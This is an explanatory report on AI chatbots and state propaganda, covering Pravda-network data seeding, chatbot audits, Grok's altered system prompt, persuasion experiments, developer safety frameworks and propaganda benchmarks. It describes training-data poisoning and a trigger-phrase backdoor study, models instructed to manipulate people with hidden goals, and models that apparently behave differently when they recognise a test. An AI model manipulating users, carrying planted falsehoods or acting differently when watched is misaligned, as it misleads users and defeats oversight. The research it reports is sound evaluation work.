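The main suspected source of planted falsehoods is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

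That is still a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release, but share may be the wrong measure. If few other websites discuss an invented biological laboratory in Armenia, a handful of pages could supply most of what a model learns about it.

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, also gave the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT to a large open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The article repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the web archive Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times. But the same test failed for a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. A Chinese network called Glassbridge mostly failed because its articles loaded through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's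 software doesn't run, so the archive saved empty pages.

None of this shows that the Pravda network has changed a model's built-in knowledge. Most of its articles appeared after Llama 3.1's training data ended. DFRLab supports its warning with an October 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. But the models in that study learned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Changing what a model says about a war is probably much harder, because many other documents contradict the false version.

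Developers can also remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter for Russian state material, with stricter rules for Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. State wording is hard to recognise after ordinary websites have copied it.

### The Pravda network and live search

A chatbot with web search can repeat a falsehood it didn't learn in training. It turns the user's question into search terms, receives a list of pages, copies extracts into the model's input and writes a summary. A propagandist only has to get a page into that list, which is easiest when nobody else has written about the subject. Someone who publishes 10,000 articles a day has many chances to be the only source on a subject.

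Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in the NewsGuard report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argued that the Pravda network was built to plant falsehoods in chatbots. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For example, it asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, though he had not banned it. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of answers, refuted them in 48% and gave no answer in 18%, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

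A month later, the academic study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much smaller problem. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites only when answering narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and never when asked about widely debunked claims.

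The researchers concluded that the cause was "data voids", topics with few reliable sources, and found little evidence that Russia had successfully groomed the chatbots. Their results count against general contamination of the models, which should have affected broader questions too. But a data void and deliberate seeding can work together. If a network invents a story about an obscure laboratory, reliable outlets will have written nothing about it, so the network both creates the void and fills it. The researchers acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Their study used few questions, all in English and all on one day.

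In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in each of five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited Russian state media or other sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Well-established outlets such as RT may be a bigger source of Russian material in chatbots than the Pravda network, which gets most of the attention. However, the test counted citations rather than false claims, and an answer can cite RT without agreeing with it.

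### Why the audits get different rates

The auditors' choice of questions can change the result more than the choice of chatbot does. In the institute's test, Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to "malicious" ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion. Each type made up a third of the questions, so the overall rate was 18%. If 90% of the questions had been neutral and 5% each of the other types, the overall rate for the same chatbots would have been about 12%.

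NewsGuard's regular audits also combine neutral questions, leading questions and requests from someone who wants to spread the claim. The last group tests whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, a different risk from misleading someone who wants the truth. Auditors pick falsehoods that are already circulating, often on subjects with little reliable coverage, so a 33% rate doesn't mean that a third of chatbots' answers about the news are false.

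Scoring can even reverse a trend. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of tests in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they did not answer fell from 31% to zero, because they had gained web search. The same results support three different descriptions:

| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
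|---|---|---|
| False claims as a share of all questions | 18% | 35% |
| False claims as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |
| Correct debunks as a share of all questions | 51% | 65% |

Chatbots became more likely both to mislead people and to correct them because they stopped declining to answer. Whether that was an improvement depends on what people did when a chatbot declined, which the audit didn't cover.

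The rate also varies widely between products. In August 2025 it was 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini and 40% for ChatGPT, according to Euronews (2025). The average changes considerably from month to month too. With non-answers counted as failures, it was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. Each audit uses only a few claims, so one difficult set can raise the average substantially. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% from a January test of 11 chatbots on 10 claims, which is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

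A more useful test compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the falsehood was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. Complete failures were also less common among the chatbots than the search engines, even though the scoring was lenient towards the search engines. A page of results passed if it contained a single relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

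The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. This matters because people see these summaries without choosing to ask a chatbot. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, which is probably true, but people who have just seen a false story are the ones likely to ask them.

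Some answers were also hard to score. When asked about a report that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It said that it could not find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

### Grok and South Africa

The company that runs a chatbot can change its answers directly, without flooding the web with false claims. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts,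 require a review of changes to them and monitor its answers around the clock.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company's software adds to the start of each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The model receives it along with the user's question and generally follows it. One edit can therefore change answers for millions of people within minutes, without retraining, and can be reversed just as quickly if someone notices.

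People noticed this change because it was clumsy. An instruction to distrust certain newspapers, applied only when a user asks about a relevant subject, would be much harder to spot. Publishing system prompts helps, but a company can also steer a model through training, by rewarding some answers over others, which leaves no instruction to read.

Chinese models offer some evidence of this deeper kind of steering. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) found that all but one of the Chinese models tested were 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to write posts based on factual criticism of China than on comparable harmless claims. In Messing's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favoured China in English as well as Chinese. If state media in the training data were the only cause, we would expect the effect mainly in Chinese, as in American models. But DeepSeek may have used more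 Chinese text in training, so this doesn't prove deliberate steering.

The eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion suggests that slipping political arguments into everyday chats changes few minds. It is less reassuring about false answers to direct questions, because someone who asks a chatbot whether an event happened has already raised the subject and wants an answer.

### When chatbots correct false beliefs

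The same ability to argue with facts can work against falsehoods. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of messages. Unlike a leaflet or standard fact-check, it could answer each person's particular evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. The result has held up well since, with Velez and colleagues citing an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind.

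However, the researchers had told the model to debunk the theories. Costello and other colleagues later asked GPT-4o to argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. A version without safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. Chatbots therefore have no built-in advantage when they argue for the truth, and their effect on people's beliefs depends a lot on how often they get the facts right.

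It also depends on how many people already believe the falsehood. Suppose that true and false answers are equally convincing and that each changes the minds of 40% of the people who could be moved by it. A chatbot repeats a certain falsehood in 25% of its answers and debunks it in the rest, and 1,000 people ask about it:

| People who believed it beforehand | Believers who stop | Others who start | Change in believers |
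|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 60 | 60 fewer |
| 100 | 30 | 90 | 60 more |

Under these assumptions, the chatbot reduces false belief only if its error rate is lower than the share of people who already believed the claim. A chatbot that is right three-quarters of the time would reduce belief in a conspiracy theory that more than a quarter of people already held, but increase belief in an obscure new rumour. Real results would probably be somewhat worse, because believers are more likely to ask leading questions, which chatbots handle less well.

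Chatbots are also likely to make the most errors on new rumours. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying only on built-in knowledge are poor fact-checkers, that web search improves them unevenly, and that supplying well-chosen evidence works better.

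Human fact-checkers therefore still matter, partly because chatbots draw on their work. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about circulating claims. For example, most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight was real. In some cases the chatbots gave correct answers a few days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, but many people may have asked before then.

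## Should developers treat this as a severe risk that can hold back a model?

Developers have good reason to measure how manipulative a model can be before they release it, but the evidence so far would not justify holding one back on those grounds alone. Companies disagree about how serious the risk is. In December 2023 OpenAI promised not to release a model that was too persuasive, but it dropped the promise about 16 months later. Google DeepMind has set a level of manipulative capability at which it would add safeguards or hold a model back, but calls this threshold exploratory. Anthropic's main safety policy has no such threshold.

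### OpenAI's persuasion category

In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2023) tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. It defined four levels of persuasion by comparing a model's output with what people can produce.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, because such articles are already common |
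| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Cheap help for biased journalism, voter drives and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or lower. A persuasion score above medium could therefore have prevented a model's release on its own.

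The main reasoning was that strong persuasion, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast, usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce content as persuasive as its abilities allow at almost no cost.

Current models probably reach the medium level, since chatbots have moved opinions more than a campaign video did in a survey experiment. They are far from the critical level, because the actions they have prompted in experiments, such as signing a petition, require very little of people.

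Deciding what would count as high is much harder. OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent". If it meant someone like the leader of a national movement, much of that person's influence comes from reputation and an existing audience. An experiment that shows a model's arguments to strangers cannot measure either. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels were speculative and said it expected to refine them.

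### The removal in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk now has to meet five criteria to be tracked. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify, but did not say which criteria it failed. The right-hand column below is a judgement based on the published research, not OpenAI's assessment.

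| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the ability to severe harm | Partly. Propaganda could help start a war, but only through many human decisions |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Poorly. Experiments measure opinions and small actions |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only in extreme cases. A manipulated election might cause neither |
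| Net new | An outcome that is impossible at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Yes for thousands of simultaneous conversations, no for a single fake |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm that nobody can feasibly repair | Disputed |

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it had other ways to deal with them. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

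*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said the change ignored people for whom persuasion may be especially dangerous, such as children and people living under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, defended the change. The researcher thought OpenAI could reasonably handle the risk through its terms of service, because manipulation is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a chemical attack.

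The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, made the most detailed case against the removal. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with ordinary persuasion, but argued that no social response could cope with a model at the old critical level. The only technical ground Mowshowitz could find for the removal was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The severity requirement seems at least as likely a ground, because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage as severe harm.

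Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had left persuasion out of its new "research categories". These are abilities that don't meet all five criteria but might still contribute to severe harm, and they include nuclear and radiological threats. The objection is convincing because poor measurements and uncertain routes to harm are reasons for more research, which is the list's stated purpose. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion elsewhere in the company. But under its policy, the group that advises on releases reviews findings in the research categories, and OpenAI made no such commitment for persuasion.

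### What the EU and California require

The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, separate from its code on marking AI content. The general-purpose code's safety chapter offers providers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act (*AI Act Documents*), but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance (*Code of Practice*, 2025).

The code lists four systemic risks that developers must consider: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies based mainly on the code. The template defines systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Damage to an election can meet that definition even if nobody is hurt.

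While the code was still a draft, some members of the European Parliament complained that it made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary, Goldman and Kahn reported. The final version of July 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of its four named risks.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explained when it published its own. The law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both SB 53 and the EU code.

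Most disinformation would fall outside a limit like this, even when the total harm is large. Losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 totalled nearly $1 billion, but they came from thousands of separate crimes and averaged only about $41,000. A false rumour that set off a deadly riot might qualify, but a campaign that changed the result of a national election without violence probably would not.

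This difference is partly about values. Better experiments could show how likely a model is to distort an election, but not whether a distorted election is as serious as 50 deaths.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI's 2026 framework puts harmful manipulation back on its list of risks and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It believes monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing a model beforehand.

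OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. Without tiers, outsiders cannot tell what level of manipulation would be unacceptable. The promise is therefore much weaker than the one from 2023, under which a high score would have blocked release.

Anthropic has likewise dealt with manipulation mainly in a document for regulators. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledged in a footnote that highly persuasive models could pose risks, but called the ability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It mentions manipulation only as something that a misaligned model might do to its users.

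Even if that policy included a persuasion threshold, crossing it would not automatically stop a release. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 does assess harmful manipulation. Anthropic says this framework is how it meets SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its scaling policy describes what it considers best practice. SB 53 largely leaves out disinformation, so the EU code is probably the main reason both Anthropic and OpenAI now list manipulation.

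Google DeepMind uses one framework for both purposes. It added manipulation to the framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Under the current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, April 2026, *Frontier Safety Framework*), a model reaches the "critical capability level" for manipulation if interactions with it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result.

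The process leading up to a release has several steps:

1. Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release.
2. If the model reaches an "alert threshold", which is meant to give early warning, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response.
3. If the model reaches the critical level, Google develops and tests safeguards, such as further training, account monitoring or user verification.
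4. It writes a safety case, a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. An internal governance body decides whether to allow the release.

Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, but not the strictest level. It reasons that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

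Google can therefore still release a model that reaches the critical level, subject to conditions, and can keep using it internally. To decide whether a model has reached that level, Google measures the harm relative to a world without generative AI. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other companies' public models can already do. Both baselines are sensible for their purposes, but a model could reach the critical level and still be approved because a competitor's model is just as manipulative.

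The definition also leaves out much of what influence operators do. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, explains that the definition concerns direct interactions between people and AI. It could therefore cover an agent that argues with someone under a false name. But most of the operators Anthropic caught used Claude to write articles, manage staff or build software, and a model could excel at all of these without being unusually manipulative in conversation.

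A member of the research organisation GovAI reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed Google's decision not to write a separate compliance document, but found little external accountability and no explanation of who can block a release. Version 3.1 introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, but none for manipulation.

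The table compares the policies and laws, including OpenAI's original policy.

| Policy or law | Version | Coverage of manipulation | Consequence for a highly manipulative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | December 2023 (replaced) | Four levels of persuasion | No release at high, no further development at critical |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | None | None under this policy |
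| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | 2026 | Listed, without tiers | No defined trigger |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 3.1, April 2026 | One exploratory level | Safeguards and a safety case before external release |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 3.4, July 2026 | No threshold | None under this policy |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | One of four named risks | The developer assesses whether the risk is acceptable |
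| California's SB 53 | 2025 | Only as part of a catastrophic risk | The developer publishes how it manages such risks |

### Can people undo the harm?

One argument against treating manipulation as a severe risk is that its effects are spread thinly and people can recover from them. The persuasion experiments partly support this, since most of GPT-4o's effect on British participants disappeared within a month without anyone correcting it.

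But correcting a false belief may not undo a decision based on it. For example, someone who learns the truth a week after an election cannot change their vote.

Mowshowitz raises a more extreme possibility, that people could not stop an AI's persuasion because it would have persuaded them not to. For example, if most people in a country trusted one chatbot above every other source, they might also believe its assurances that it was harmless.

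Mowshowitz's scenario would probably require control over what people hear as well as very strong arguments. In the eight-week field experiment, covert messages made people more suspicious of the assistant but barely changed their opinions. Chatbots can also argue against each other's claims. The scenario is more plausible where a government or company controls most sources of information. No experiment has shown that a current model could bring it about where people have many sources.

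A gradual loss of public trust might also be hard to reverse, although researchers have not separated AI's contribution from other causes. A threshold for persuasive ability might miss this harm, because many mediocre fakes could cause it.

### What can a test before release predict?

Critics of pre-release testing are right that distribution matters a great deal. The eight-week covert campaign moved opinions only about one-sixteenth as far as a single conversation with the assistant's default model had in an earlier test, so a prediction based on that test would have greatly overestimated the campaign's effect.

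Evidence from real operations supports the same conclusion. The Russian operation that OpenAI rated highest used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to superiors, so a persuasion test would have revealed almost nothing about its reach. King also cautions that behaviour in Google's laboratory studies may not predict real-world behaviour.

A test can still be useful without predicting the final harm. If a new model changes minds twice as much per conversation as the old one, and it reaches the same people in the same way, its total effect will be about twice as large. The test measures only the effect per conversation, so the developer needs other evidence about whom the model reaches and how.

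Tests for biological weapons have a similar gap. OpenAI measures whether a model gives useful help, although an attacker would also need materials and equipment. But experts can describe fairly precisely how that help could lead to mass deaths, so they have a better idea of which abilities to test. Nobody has an equally clear account of how a nine-point change on an opinion scale would lead to a catastrophe.

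### When does monitoring fail?

OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense only while the company runs the model itself. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot see most uses of the model or withdraw it, and Google DeepMind warns that users may be able to remove the safeguards. This is the clearest reason to test for manipulation before release, but it applies mainly to open-weight models, because a developer that discovers a problem with a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it.

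OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 policy that publishing a model's weights changes the risk, and lists publication as a possible reason for new tests. But the policy would not require a test of how persuasive the model is, because persuasion is no longer a tracked category.

Monitoring a hosted model can also be slow. The Iranian operators who used ChatGPT to polish articles placed them in real publications for about 15 months before OpenAI exposed the operation. But a pre-release test with a persuasion threshold would probably not have stopped them, since they mostly needed fluent English and had many other ways to get it.

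Holding a model back also achieves little if free models are nearly as persuasive, so a developer would need evidence that its new model was much more persuasive than those. But if every company reasons this way, none might ever hold a model back. Google DeepMind says some of its safeguards will benefit society much less unless other developers adopt them too.

### Could a model cross the line unnoticed?

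Mowshowitz argues that developers need to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. The British experiments suggest that scale alone is unlikely to cause a sudden jump, so developers would have plenty of warning as training runs grow. At the predicted gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, doubling an effect of 10.6 points would take more than six such increases, or about four million times as much computation.

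Refinement after the initial training can change a model much faster. If the effect kept growing at the pace seen between the two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, it would double in about 17 months, but one pair of models is far too little evidence for a forecast.

A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how persuasive it is, as the comparison between Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed. A company that tests only coding, mathematics and science could therefore release a much more persuasive model without realising it. Google DeepMind, at least, told Axios in 2025 that it was tracking persuasiveness with new evaluations that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*).

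There is less support for the idea that the danger suddenly grows past a certain point. Measured effects have increased gradually, and no study has found a point at which persuasion becomes uncontrollable. A threshold may still be useful as a fixed point where a company has to stop and look more closely, even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

Setting that number too low would also block useful models, because the skills that let a model promote a conspiracy theory can help it talk someone out of one. A company that found a large increase could instead release the model only through its own service, limit automated political messaging and delay publishing the weights while it investigated.

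## How can capability tests track the risk?

Researchers can now test how persuasive a model is, how readily it writes propaganda and how well it runs a simulated campaign. None of the tests described here measures how much a model would help a real influence operation. Measuring that would require an experiment comparing teams that use a frontier model with teams that use a free one or no AI.

### Tests on people

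Efficacy is how far a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, and propensity is how often it tries to manipulate them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both for Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with a total of 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and then gave their view again. The researchers assigned them at random to learn in different ways:

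- Some turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.
- Some talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. Its instructions told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- The rest talked with Gemini when it had both a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, investment funds and health supplements involved, and told them so at the end.

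The table shows shares calculated from the paper's counts. People "switched" if they moved from the opposing side to the side the cards or chatbot had argued for.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
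| Finance: invested some of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative techniques. It flagged at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal and no such instructions. But the instructions made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds about a policy or acted on it, even though they more than tripled the share of replies containing a manipulative technique.

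One likely reason is that Gemini's ordinary arguments caused most of the changes of mind, since the efficacy measure counts them all, whatever the cause. Some techniques may also backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

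A developer could therefore train a model to use fewer manipulative techniques, then report a lower propensity even though the model was just as persuasive. The opposite mistake is also possible. In the health studies, the chatbot with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, so testing only that version would have missed the effect of instructing it to manipulate.

Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Indian results differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action in the policy and health studies, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A developer that tests only British or American volunteers could misjudge the risk elsewhere.

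These studies compared Gemini 3 Pro with cards rather than with a human persuader or a weaker model. This is their main weakness as a guide to uplift, because they can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro added anything to what an operator already had. Akbulut and colleagues also say they did not assess AI as a tool for producing an influence campaign's content.

OpenAI's early tests compared AI with people. For its GPT-4o system card in 2024, the company surveyed more than 3,800 Americans and found that the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human ones, and its spoken conversations 65% as much. In another test, raters compared AI replies with human replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's models outscored roughly 80% to 90% of the human replies. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models on both people and other models. It placed most of the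 models it tested in a "yellow zone" for persuasion and manipulation, above its early-warning line but below the red line it considered intolerable.

Those results are now too old to describe current models. Akbulut and colleagues cite later experiments in which models were more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade.

### Tests of willingness

Testing whether a model will write propaganda is much cheaper, because it doesn't need human participants. InfoOps Bench, which Quelle and colleagues published in July 2026, uses claims from real state campaigns. Its software collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It extracts claims that could do serious harm if believed, removes duplicates and any claims that fact-checking software rates as true, and selects 50.

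The researchers then ask each model in four ways to write a social media post based on each claim. Some requests are plain, and others give the model a role, such as a news influencer. None of them mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. A judge model classifies each reply by whether it kept the claim as it was, made it worse, or removed most or all of the harm. The compliance rate is the share of replies that kept the claim or made it worse, and the "integrity" score is the remaining share.

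Integrity scores across 17 models from eight companies ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model could score well while still writing posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one every time, but in more than half of them it left out the claim or removed most of the harm. The Ministral models often added made-up details, and in one example a small Ministral model added an accusation about weaponised diseases to the original claim.

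A high score may mean only that a model avoids politics. To check for this, the researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as Finland joining NATO.

| Model | Compliance on propaganda | Compliance on harmless facts | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% | 62 |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 51 |
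| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 35 |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 5 |

The gap is a better measure of judgement than the integrity score. By that measure, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did as well as the Claude models, although it complied more often with propaganda requests. Part of Haiku's lead came from general caution. It tended to add unrequested advice about journalism ethics to harmless posts, which the judge counted as weakening them. In the control that asked for factual criticism of China, Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of 200 requests before the model could answer.

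Newer models did not always refuse more often. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The plain request produced higher compliance than any of the elaborate ones.

The tests were only in English. The judge agreed with human raters 92.3% of the time, so differences of a few points between models mean little. More importantly, operators can switch to a model that refuses less often, such as Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which complied with 78% of propaganda requests.

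Requests in real operations may also look more innocent than those in the benchmark, as the French agency's requests to rewrite news articles did.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, tests whether models will argue for extreme positions by telling them to persuade someone of a statement and recording whether they try. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to terrorism and child sexual abuse. In August 2025, many leading models refused to help with a crime but agreed to persuade someone else to commit it. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of cases.

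*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models in February. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, although its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done so in only 35% of cases. But Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when it used little reasoning before answering and about 25% when it used more. It was 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

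The improvement in GPT and Claude shows that developers can train models to refuse such requests. But the improvement was much smaller on topics closer to ordinary influence operations. The two models refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's general safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked a specific choice Mythos made to internal signs that it had recognised a test, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits were not about propaganda, and Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed Mythos's behaviour. Still, a low compliance rate is less reassuring if the model would have complied with a request it thought was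 real.

### Simulated campaigns

Asking a model for one post doesn't test the many other steps in a campaign. IO Factory, by Olejnik and colleagues, simulates the whole process on an artificial social network. In the main experiments, language models played 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 covert operators, while another program coordinated the operators. A further run had 100,000 users and 10,000 operators, mainly to show that the software could handle that many accounts.

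Opinions can drift in a simulation even without a campaign, so the researchers ran each experiment twice, once with the operators and once without. They kept the users, the platform and the rules the same. Their measure, called directional lift, is:

**lift = average change with the campaign − average change without it**

The sign of the lift is reversed when a campaign aims to lower something. For example, if trust in public institutions fell by 0.1 points without a campaign and by 0.5 with one (invented figures), the campaign's lift would be 0.4.

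Across 13 such pairs of runs, the average lift on a 10-point scale was 0.132 in support for eating insects, 0.130 in trust in Russia and 0.336 in distrust of public institutions. All three lifts were statistically significant, but this means only that the simulation produced similar results each time.

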